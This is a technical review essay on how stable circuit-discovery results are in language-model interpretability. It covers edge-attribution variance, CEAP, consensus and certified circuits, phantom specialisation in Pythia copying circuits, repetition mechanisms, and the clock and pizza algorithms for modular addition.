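Palit, Draye and colleagues (August 2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for what attribution graphs of entirely different prompts have in common. Their graphs explain the score of a linear probe rather than the model's next word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from the model's internal state.

Palit and colleagues traced 100 prompts for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. In Gemma-2-2B, the graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They conclude that the graphs share a core but differ outside it.

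The features in this core recur often, but not in every graph. One of the main toxicity features, which responds to insults about a person's intelligence, appeared in about half of the prompts. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative texts, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than its sentiment.

A random feature is also a weak comparison, because most features are inactive on any given prompt. Features that rarely appear can hardly predict the probe's score, so choosing the best predictors already favours common ones.

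The study neither rewords a prompt nor holds an answer fixed, so it can't show whether the circuit behind an answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Its experiments do suggest that the features behind a concept are largely separate from those behind the next word. When Palit and colleagues removed features that appeared only in the graph for the next word, that word changed in 92–100% of cases while the probe's score hardly changed. When they removed features that appeared only in the toxicity graph, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next word never changed. A model could therefore represent toxicity with the same features in every prompt even if the features that produce its next word differ between prompts.

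## How much of the measured drift comes from the discovery method?

Researchers estimate a circuit from a limited set of prompts, so the result can change even when neither the model nor the wording does.

### From edge scores to a circuit

In their variance analysis, which they released in October 2025 and later revised, Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a problem of statistical estimation. Methods in the EAP family work in three steps:

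1. Score each edge on each prompt. For an edge $e$, a prompt $x$ and its corrupted copy $x'$, the exact score is $Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$. Here $M_e$ is the value the edge carries and $Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. EAP and its variants approximate this score.
2. Average each edge's scores over the dataset. The target is the average over all prompts of that kind, but researchers only have a sample.
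3. Keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero and drop the rest.

The last step, which keeps only the highest-scoring edges, can turn a tiny change in the scores into a large change in the circuit. Suppose three edges have average scores of 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30, and the method keeps two of them. If a new sample of prompts raises the last score from 0.30 to 0.32, that edge replaces the one at 0.31. The old and new circuits then share one edge out of three, so the overlap drops from 1 to 1/3.

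How often this happens depends on the number of prompts and how much the scores vary between them. The table below gives the chance that the edge with a true average of 0.30 scores higher than the one with 0.31 in a given sample, assuming that their errors are independent and roughly normal.

| Prompts in the sample | Scores vary by half their mean | Scores vary by their whole mean |
|---|---|---|
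| 100 | 32% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 23% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 1% |

More data solves the problem in this example because the two edges have different true averages. If those averages were equal, the choice between the edges would remain a coin toss however many prompts the researcher used.

### Exact scores vary too

The two columns roughly match what Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, on IOI and on Greater-Than, the task of completing a year with a later one. When they computed the exact score of every edge on each prompt, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So the approximation adds noise, but the exact scores also vary across prompts.

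They rightly conclude that an edge's causal effect is not a fixed property of the model, but that effect can vary even if the model uses the same edges for every prompt. If the model responds twice as strongly to one prompt as to another, every edge could score twice as high on it without any change in their ranking. Averaging also removes much of the variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves a standard error of about 1.6% of the mean. An error of that size can change which of two borderline edges is included in the circuit, but it is unlikely to remove the strongest ones.

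### Changing the data and the settings

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on bootstrapped, new and paraphrased datasets to see how this variation affects whole circuits. The overall averages given earlier combine results that differ between the models and between the three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement). The table shows the average overlap for each combination of model and task that they report under all three conditions.

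| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On IOI, paraphrasing changed the circuits about as much as generating new prompts did. Only one row, Greater-Than in the base Llama model, shows clearly more change after paraphrasing.

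The bootstrap column is puzzling because bootstrapping is meant to show how much results would vary between new datasets of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. The circuits also worked much worse under bootstrapping. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits did not match the full model's output on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new datasets. The two conditions probably differed in some other way, perhaps in dataset size or source, so the low bootstrap figures may not be a good guide to ordinary sampling noise.

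A high overlap can also be misleading. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the overlap was 1.00, but most of the circuits listed for that task have only one edge.

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings, such as the EAP variant, the kind of ablation, and whether they combined scores by sum or median. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared seven circuits per task with the median circuit of the set. Given the circuits' sizes, the lowest overlaps were equivalent to three shared edges on Greater-Than (0.086) and one on IOI (0.071).

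These tiny IOI circuits disagree with the full model on 69–82% of prompts, so their differences are weak evidence of how stable a working circuit would be. Differences in circuit size also distort some of the overlap scores. In the base Llama model, one setting returned 448 edges for IOI, and its overlap with the median circuit was only 0.016. The median circuit has seven edges, and a 448-edge circuit that contains all seven would have an overlap of 0.016 with it.

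In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between them was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. They point out that changing the amplitude changes the question, because the edges that pass on a small disturbance need not be the ones that pass on a large one. Circuits found at different amplitudes could therefore differ and both be correct.

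When they varied several of these choices at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges between them, or 1.4%. About half of the 464 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and the most common one appeared in 91.5%. The settings strongly affect which edges a circuit contains, but the edges come from a small part of the graph. Chen and colleagues also found that repeated searches kept returning to a limited pool of edges, although in their experiments even the arbitrary order in which ACDC visits attention heads changed the circuit.

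### When a bad score comes from the metric

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variance:

- **Resampling variance:** the circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution.
- **Rephrasing variance:** the circuit changes when the prompts are worded differently.
- **Sample-wise variance:** the circuit stays the same, but its faithfulness differs widely from prompt to prompt.

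They argue that sample-wise variance is mostly harmless. Suppose the full model's output changes by 0.80 between the corrupted and clean prompts, and the circuit's by 0.60. Faithfulness, the circuit's change divided by the full model's, is then 0.75. On another prompt, the full model's output might change by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, giving a faithfulness of 21. The two changes differ by 0.20 on both prompts, but the second score is extreme because its denominator is close to zero.

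In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, extreme scores tended to occur on prompts where the full model's output hardly changed, and the unnormalised gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there. Wu and colleagues also found that when the full model responds strongly, the most important edges gain more than the others, so a circuit of a given size captures a larger share of the total. They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, which gives less weight to prompts with a weak response.

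### A better score for each edge

To reduce resampling variance, Wu and colleagues propose CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. At each step $k$ it measures the slope $g_k$, which is how steeply the output responds to the edge's value $a_k$. The two methods combine the slopes differently:

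$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the edge's total change, as if the edge changed by the same amount at every step. CEAP multiplies the slope at each step by the edge's change at that step.

An example from their proof shows why this matters. An edge's value rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path. The output rises one for one with it in the first and last stretches and doesn't respond at all in the middle one. The edge's real effect is therefore 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies an average slope of 2/3 by a total rise of 5/3 and gets 10/9. The example has another edge with a real effect of 1, which both methods score correctly, so EAP-IG ranks the weaker edge higher. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores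 three times too large, but their order is the same.)

Wu and colleagues prove that ranking edges by conductance, the quantity CEAP is based on, is always correct when the edges' effects simply add up. Later components in a transformer combine these effects in more complicated ways, so the proof gives reason to expect better rankings but doesn't guarantee them.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, with the same three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used. From about 10,000 prompts per task they drew four samples of 1,000, extracted a circuit from each, and compared all six pairs. They did this separately for each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, depending on the template and the circuit size. They call the reduction in variance substantial, but they show it only as curves and give no overall figure.

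CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. Both methods score edges in the intact model, but the faithfulness test holds every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value, and the network can respond quite differently under those conditions.

### Differences that better scoring does not remove

Wu and colleagues argue that the variation in circuits across rephrased prompts, by contrast, is real. They used CEAP to extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, then compared the circuits across templates. The clearest result was for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

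As in the experiment by Franco and colleagues, the groups also serve as a repeat-extraction baseline, because noise in the method would have lowered the overlap within the groups too.

But many of these templates differ in much more than wording. One prompt begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", so the next verb must agree with a noun near the start. Another begins "The teachers the parent", so the verb must agree with the last word. Attention heads have to carry the noun's number to the end of the first prompt, but in the second the noun is already at the end. We would therefore expect different circuits even if the model had a single general method for agreement.

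The IOI templates are closer to true rewordings, with seven wordings in each of the two name orders. The circuits also differed across these templates. But in GPT-2 small, the researchers had to allow 6,000 edges per circuit, nearly a fifth of the graph, and the circuits still fell short of the target for average faithfulness.

Wu and colleagues also tested each of the two agreement circuits above on the other circuit's prompt. The circuits overlapped by 0.126. On the "senators" prompt, the circuit for "The teachers the parent" kept most of the model's preference for the correct verb form, scoring 0.26 against the full model's 0.35. When the "senators" circuit was tested on the "teachers" prompt, the score fell from 0.12 to −0.22, so the wrong form became more likely than the correct one.

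They take the negative score to mean that the borrowed circuit pushed the output in the wrong direction, but the circuit may have had little effect. A circuit that did nothing would leave the model at its score for the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents". That prompt calls for the opposite verb form, so its score could also be negative, but they don't report it.

### Is a circuit for the whole task impossible?

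Wu and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from these results. They argue that no circuit can explain and control the model's behaviour on a whole task, because people can express the task in countless templates and different templates activate different circuits. They call finding such a circuit potentially "challenging" in the abstract of the full paper, but "impossible" in the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

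The stronger claim of impossibility doesn't follow from this experiment, which doesn't test whether the number of distinct circuits keeps growing as researchers add templates. The 30 agreement templates in GPT-2 small seem to fall into just two groups. If new templates kept falling into those groups, two circuits would cover the task, however many templates there were.

The claim also depends on treating circuits with different edges as different explanations. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used the same heads for harder IOI prompts, with some additional edges. So a description in terms of heads or algorithms could cover prompts that no single small set of edges covers.

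The evidence does support caution about steering a model's behaviour by intervening on a circuit, since an intervention that works on the tested templates may not work on new ones. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity between template circuits as a rough guide to how far an intervention will generalise.

They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have mostly zero weights, merge their template circuits. The models were small transformers for Python code. When the task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model of similar quality. On the other task, deciding what follows "else" or "elif", the overlap was 0.39 in both. Making the sparse models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but it also raised the overlap between the two tasks, so the models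 may just have been reusing the same parts for everything.

### Keeping the edges that survive every setting

Other researchers accept that circuits vary and try to find the part that doesn't. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used bootstrapping to identify edges with consistent scores. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applies a similar idea to the cut-off. He traces one attribution graph for one prompt, prunes it with several pairs of thresholds, and records how often each edge survives:

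$$s(e) = \frac{\text{settings in which } e \text{ survives}}{\text{all settings}}$$

Edges that survive every setting form the consensus circuit. Edges that survive at least half of the settings, but not all, count as "contingent", and the rest count as noise.

Parekh combines a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, and vice versa. If the thresholds only went from loose to strict, the edges kept at every setting would just be those kept at the strictest one.

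Across nine such settings, pairs of pruned circuits overlapped by only 0.33 on average in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The model, prompt and underlying graph were identical, so the differences between circuits come entirely from the choice of thresholds.

The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the pruned circuits combined, yet their edges carried 81% of the graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average. Replacing the same number of nodes with similar influence shifted it by 1.6, and replacing the nodes from all the settings together shifted it by 34.2. The consensus nodes therefore affect the output, but they leave out much of what the other nodes contribute.

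An edge's survival also depends heavily on its strength. In a test with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times as much influence as those that survived only one. The score measures only whether edges survive a change of thresholds, and only on short factual prompts in two small models. It doesn't measure whether an edge would survive a reworded prompt or a different kind of attribution graph.

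### Guarantees against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a formal guarantee in *Certified Circuits*. They run a discovery method 1,000 times, and in each run every example in the dataset has probability $p$ of being deleted. An edge goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise its status is undecided, and in practice it also stays out.

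The guarantee relies on the fact that a changed example can't affect a run that deletes it. If someone changes $r$ examples, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, so an edge's share of the votes can change by at most $1 - p^r$. An edge that starts above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r)$ is at least one half, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

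With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers one changed example. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the researchers estimate the votes from a finite number of runs.

Anani and colleagues prove something weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays unchanged. In this example, a single change could reduce an edge's share from 95% to 55%. The edge would still have a majority but would fall below the 95% threshold, so a new run of the procedure could leave it undecided.

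The tests were mainly on image classifiers. Certified circuits found using different kinds of images usually overlapped more than ordinary ones did. The only language model tested was GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts for each of three tasks and EAP-IG as the underlying method. On prompts like those used for discovery, certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones needed fewer edges. They kept 12.9% of the graph for IOI, compared with 30% for ordinary circuits, and 1% for Greater-Than, compared with 4%. On altered prompts for a harder version of IOI, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy and ordinary ones 85%. These figures come from the best combination of $p$ and $\tau$ for each task, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

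For the language tasks, the guarantees cover between 8 and 59 changed prompts. The largest guarantees require deleting 99% of the data, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. Even a guarantee for 59 changes would not cover the usual test for circuit drift, which rewords all 100 prompts.

Stability of this kind can also hide real differences. Suppose half the prompts have one name order and half have the other, and the model uses some edges for only one order. When each run uses a single prompt, those edges appear in about half the runs, so the procedure leaves them undecided. The certified circuit would then contain only the edges the model uses for both orders, however much its computation differs between them.

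### What is left for the model

None of these studies calculates what percentage of circuit drift comes from the method and what percentage from the model, and Méloux and colleagues list that as future work. Their figures do allow a rough comparison of how much overlap is lost in a repeat extraction and after a rewording.

For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B, new datasets reduced the overlap by 0.26 from a perfect score, and paraphrases reduced it by 0.36, so about 72% of the paraphrase drift would have appeared without any change in wording. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the same calculation gives 92%. In the other three rows of the table, new datasets changed the circuits at least as much as paraphrases did, so none of the drift can be attributed to the wording. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, about 97% of the difference between circuits for common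 and rare words in Pythia-1.4B also appeared between repeats.

These percentages are rough, because losses of overlap aren't strictly additive and a noisy method can hide a small change in the model. They also apply only to minor changes in the prompt. For the agreement templates in GPT-2 small, most of the difference remains after allowing for variation between repeats, since circuits overlap substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups.

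Part of that remainder may still come from the experiment's design. Changing the template also changes the corrupted prompt, and EAP-IG and CEAP both score an edge by what changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. When one template's corrupted prompt changes the first noun and another's changes the last, the methods trace different information through the model.

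## When two circuits look different, do they compute different things?

Repeating an extraction shows how much of the difference between two circuits is noise. Circuits that differ by more than noise can still carry out the same computation through different connections between the model's components. In five Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that look specialised for different inputs, but tests of the circuits' function showed no corresponding difference. They call this mismatch phantom specialisation.

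Other researchers have described the opposite case, in which networks give the same output through computations that really differ. Circuit diagrams may look much the same in both cases.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a copying task because copying follows the same rule for every word, so rare and common words shouldn't need different mechanisms.

The researchers counted how often each word appears in the Pile, the public text collection used to train Pythia, and sorted the words into four frequency bands. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. Rare words tend to be longer and more often contain capital letters, so the researchers used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. This left 703 words per band. A fifth condition, the control, mixes the bands and includes common words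 more often, as in ordinary text.

They chose ACDC's pruning threshold using only the control condition, so that the threshold wouldn't suit one band better than another.

### Why the circuits look specialised

Circuits from the same band overlap 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands. The share of a circuit's edges that appear in all five conditions also falls from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest, which could mean that larger models have more circuitry for particular kinds of word.

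The number of prompts could also explain the trend with model size. ACDC used 256 prompts per circuit in the two smallest models, but 128, 96 and 64 in the others so that the larger models would fit into memory. Fewer prompts give noisier estimates, which would lower the overlap in larger models even if their mechanisms were no more varied.

The lopsided transfer between bands could also suggest specialisation. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 20.4 points higher on common words than circuits for common words did on rarer ones. The gap was 4.7 to 13.8 points in the other models.

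Part of the gap arises because common words are easier for a pruned model, regardless of where its circuit came from. Tested on the word-frequency bands they came from, the 1.4B circuits average 90.7% for more common words and 82.9% for rarer ones, which accounts for 7.8 points. Another 11.2 points arise because the common-word circuits do worse on rare words than the rare-word circuits do. The last 1.4 points arise because the rare-word circuits do better than the common-word circuits even on common words.

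The rare-word circuits do better on both sets of words, whereas specialised circuits should each do best on their own. We would expect this result if the rare-word circuits just contained more of the same mechanism. They have about 21% more edges, which fits the researchers' view that the asymmetry comes from circuit size. Comparing circuits of equal size would test that explanation more directly.

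### Transfer efficiency

An edge that exists because the model treats rare words differently should help with rare words much more than with common ones. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues start from the universal core, which is the set of edges that appear in all five conditions. For a condition $b$, they add a further set of edges $S_b$ from that condition's circuit and measure how much accuracy rises on the prompts of a condition $b'$:

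$$\Delta_{b \to b'} = \text{Acc}(\text{core} + S_b,\; b') - \text{Acc}(\text{core},\; b')$$

Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other four conditions, divided by the gain on the circuit's own condition:

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_{b \to b}}$$

A value of 1 means the added edges help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means they help only their own condition.

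| Pythia model | Accuracy of the core alone | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 29.5% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points | 81.4% |
| 160M | 61.8% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points | 92.6% |
| 410M | 51.4% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points | 96.4% |
| 1B | 41.7% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points | 94.4% |
| 1.4B | 12.4% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points | 97.0% |

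Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so the larger gain clearly depends on which edges are added. The edges that produced it raise accuracy almost as much for other words.

Which edges were added is less clear. The paper defines $S_b$ as the edges found only in condition $b$. But in every model, the gain on the circuit's own condition equals, to three decimal places, the gap between the core's accuracy and the full circuit's. The added set therefore seems to be everything in the circuit outside the core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share. An edge that four of the five conditions share would naturally help the others. So the table is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but it provides little evidence about the edges unique to one condition.

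The rise in transfer efficiency with model size also needs careful interpretation. The gain on the circuit's own condition exceeds the gain on the others by 2.3 points in both the smallest and largest models. The ratio improves only because its denominator, the gain on the circuit's own condition, is six times as large in the largest model.

### The edges that only one condition uses

Other measurements do isolate the edges unique to one condition, and these edges look mostly like noise. Used alone, they give essentially zero accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction, only about 1% of these edges appeared in all three runs, compared with 57–82% of the edges in the universal core.

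They also ranked every edge in the model by its EAP-IG score, which ACDC doesn't use. In Pythia-1.4B, where a circuit has about 2,300 edges, a typical core edge ranks around 900th and a typical edge unique to one band ranks around 7,400th. This supports the idea that ACDC selects among many edges of marginal importance.

A looser core, made up of the edges in a band's circuit that appear in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99% of the performance gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model above 70M. These looser cores also overlap more across bands than the full circuits do (0.656 compared with 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B). Part of that increase comes from the definition, since sets whose edges each appeared in exactly three conditions would already overlap by about a third.

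The universal core also contains the components expected to do the copying. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend strongly from the end of the prompt to the target word belong to the universal core.

Comparing different runs on the same band leads to the same conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appear in all three extractions for a band, yet each circuit works about as well on prompts from another run as on those from its own.

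As a further check, the researchers built circuits with EAP-IG. These circuits shared 28–60% of their edges with ACDC's and, at every size, did at most 4.6 points better on their own band than on others. However, at ACDC's circuit sizes they recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, and they needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half of it.

### A small advantage that remains

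Circuits found with ACDC do slightly better on their own condition in every model, and the difference is statistically reliable. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because it disappears when they set the removed edges to zero. The table gives the advantage in percentage points under the three kinds of ablation.

| Pythia model | Resampled values | Zeros | Averages |
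|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| 1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The zeros are weak evidence in the three larger models because their circuits fall below 0.4% accuracy under zero ablation, and a circuit that fails on all words can't do better on its own words.

Under mean ablation, the larger models still work to some extent, and the advantage is two to four times as large as with resampled values. Transfer efficiency falls to 65.7% in Pythia-1.4B. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the estimates are noisy, and the universal core scores close to zero under mean ablation in these models.

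A result can be significant with one kind of ablation and not with another even if the two results don't really differ. The paper makes this point about a second task, and it applies here too. So there may still be a small real difference between bands. With resampled values, the transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

### Keeping a component's edges or only the circuit's

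The transfer results come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges selected for the circuit. Source-level evaluation would have kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit. A first-layer head in Pythia-1.4B has 392 outgoing edges, so if ACDC selects one of them, source-level evaluation keeps all 392.

Source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, makes weak circuits look excellent. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core scores 12.4% with only its own edges and 97.4% under source-level evaluation. The full circuit, which contains the core, scores 87.9% with only its own edges. In Pythia-70M, the core scores 51.3% under source-level evaluation, slightly more than the whole model's average of 49.4%.

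### Swapping internal states between bands

The interchange interventions avoid this problem by using the whole model instead of an extracted circuit. Swaps between bands succeeded about as often as swaps within a band, with a difference of at most 0.4 points in any model.

But Bayat Makou and colleagues made these swaps at the layer where swapping worked best. In the three smallest models, that was the final layer, where a swap has to succeed whenever the model answers the other prompt correctly. In the two largest models, only two layers remained after the swap. The swaps show that the final stages treat the bands alike, but they don't test how the model found the word to copy.

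Word frequency does make a difference earlier in the model. Pythia-1.4B settles on its final prediction about seven of its 24 layers later for rare words than for common ones. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to see which word the model would predict at that point. A version of the lens with separately trained corrections showed a similar delay. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, although late MLP blocks contribute slightly more for rare words. The model could be taking longer over the same computation, but the circuits alone aren't enough to confirm that.

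### Would the tests notice a real difference?

The tests might have found no specialisation here because they cannot detect it. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task in which they knew that the model used two different mechanisms. The first token of each prompt is a cue. With one cue, the model must find the earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. With the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer it memorised during training. For example, if the prompt contains "k m" and ends in "k", the answer is "m" under the first rule but might be "z" under the second.

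They trained ten small four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before looking for any circuits, they checked whether the rules relied on different components. In six of the seven models, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

The same procedure used for the word bands found clear differences in all six models. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes. The copying circuits were roughly twice as large as the others, so overlap between rules could not have been much above 0.46 even if the larger circuits had contained all of the smaller ones. Transfer tests gave stronger evidence of a difference, because circuits tested on the other rule scored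 57.7%, close to guessing between the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency was −0.056.

So the procedure can detect two mechanisms when they are almost completely separate. It may miss a small difference within a shared mechanism, which is the more plausible kind of specialisation for rare and common words.

### Repeating the study with verbs

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement. In this task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. Only three of the frequency bands had nouns of matching length. Transfer efficiency across them ranged from 94% to 99%. Circuits did better on their own band by 0.2 to 1.9 points, and only the 1.9-point advantage, in Pythia-410M, remained significant after correcting for the five models tested.

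Edges shared by at least three conditions again recovered almost all of a circuit's accuracy. Circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the idea that circuit size caused the asymmetry in the copying task.

The replication is a weaker test of phantom specialisation, though. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated circuits from one band, and in Pythia-410M slightly more, so there was little apparent specialisation to test. The replication also left out the interchange interventions and the comparison of source-level and edge-level evaluation.

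Neither task tests for finer kinds of specialisation. Because ACDC doesn't distinguish token positions, two bands could use the same edge at different positions and ACDC would still find the same circuit. A separate attribution check found slight differences of this kind. The experiments also didn't cover differences between learned features inside a component, or models larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

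### Two ways to repeat a sentence

Language models sometimes write the same text over and over. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) argue in *Repetitions are not all alike* that different mechanisms can cause this behaviour. They studied three Pythia models, mainly the one with 1.4 billion parameters. They gave that model the openings of 16,000 sentences. When it always chose the most likely next token, it started repeating itself 82% of the time.

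They kept the prompts that led to repetition as the natural condition. For the in-context condition, they took each repeated passage and presented it twice as the prompt. The model continued both kinds of prompt with the same text, but several internal measurements differed:

- **Confidence:** in the natural condition, the model gave the repeated words a high probability from the start. In the in-context condition, the probability began low and rose sharply around the second repetition.
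- **Attention heads:** heads (4,4) and (9,9) favoured repetition in both conditions, but later in the natural one. Head (8,12) favoured it only in the natural condition, and head (10,2) only in the in-context condition.
- **Random sampling:** when the model sampled among likely tokens and the prompt already contained several repetitions, in-context prompts kept producing the same passage. Natural prompts still led to repetition, but often of different text.

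Some of the difference in confidence comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. For the natural prompts, they chose text that the model was most likely to continue with this passage. The in-context prompts leave out the text that led up to the passage, so the passage is bound to be harder to predict the first time it appears. The sampling test depends on the same probabilities, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

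The differences between heads are more informative about the mechanism. To measure them, Mahaut and Franzon trained a map from each head's output to the vocabulary and compared the word that would continue the repetition with the most likely word that would break it. This can show what information a head carries, but the rest of the model may not use it. They did not test whether removing heads stopped the repetition.

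In their interpretation, a natural prompt first causes repetition through small contributions from many heads. Once the prompt contains two copies of the passage, the in-context copying mechanism also starts to work. That would explain why heads (4,4) and (9,9) become active later in the natural condition, and why the two conditions grow more alike over time. In Pythia-70M, the two conditions were already similar, and both relied on the same two heads. The evidence fits two partly separate mechanisms better than one, but it is weaker than the evidence from the two-rule task, where removing components confirmed the separation.

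### The clock and the pizza

An older example comes from tiny networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Nanda and colleagues had found that such networks place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and reports that many similar networks use a different method, the pizza algorithm.

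The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. If their angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\; \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 1. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. Each sum has its own line, like the cuts through the centre of a pizza, so the network can identify the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

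The two algorithms can give the same answers, but the confidence of a network that uses the pizza method should vary with the difference between the two numbers, while in the ideal clock algorithm only the sum matters. This is because the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are. For 4 and 10, which are opposite each other on the dial, the midpoint is exactly at the centre and gives no information about the sum. A network that uses the pizza method needs other circles, with the numbers in a different order, to handle such pairs.

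Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two algorithms when they changed the networks' width and the strength of attention. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. The study compared separately trained networks, so its results don't show that a single network switches algorithms from prompt to prompt.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), questions how different the clock and pizza methods are, arguing that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. In the networks, each group of neurons gives high scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer gets a high score from every group. In a pizza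 network that adds numbers modulo 59, the answers that one group scores highly are about four apart. A clock network contains groups of the same kind.

Both descriptions can be correct. The networks combine the two numbers on each circle differently, but they use several circles in similar ways to single out an answer. The abstract description is more useful for explaining what the networks have in common, but it omits the step that makes their confidence vary in different ways.

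### Telling the two situations apart

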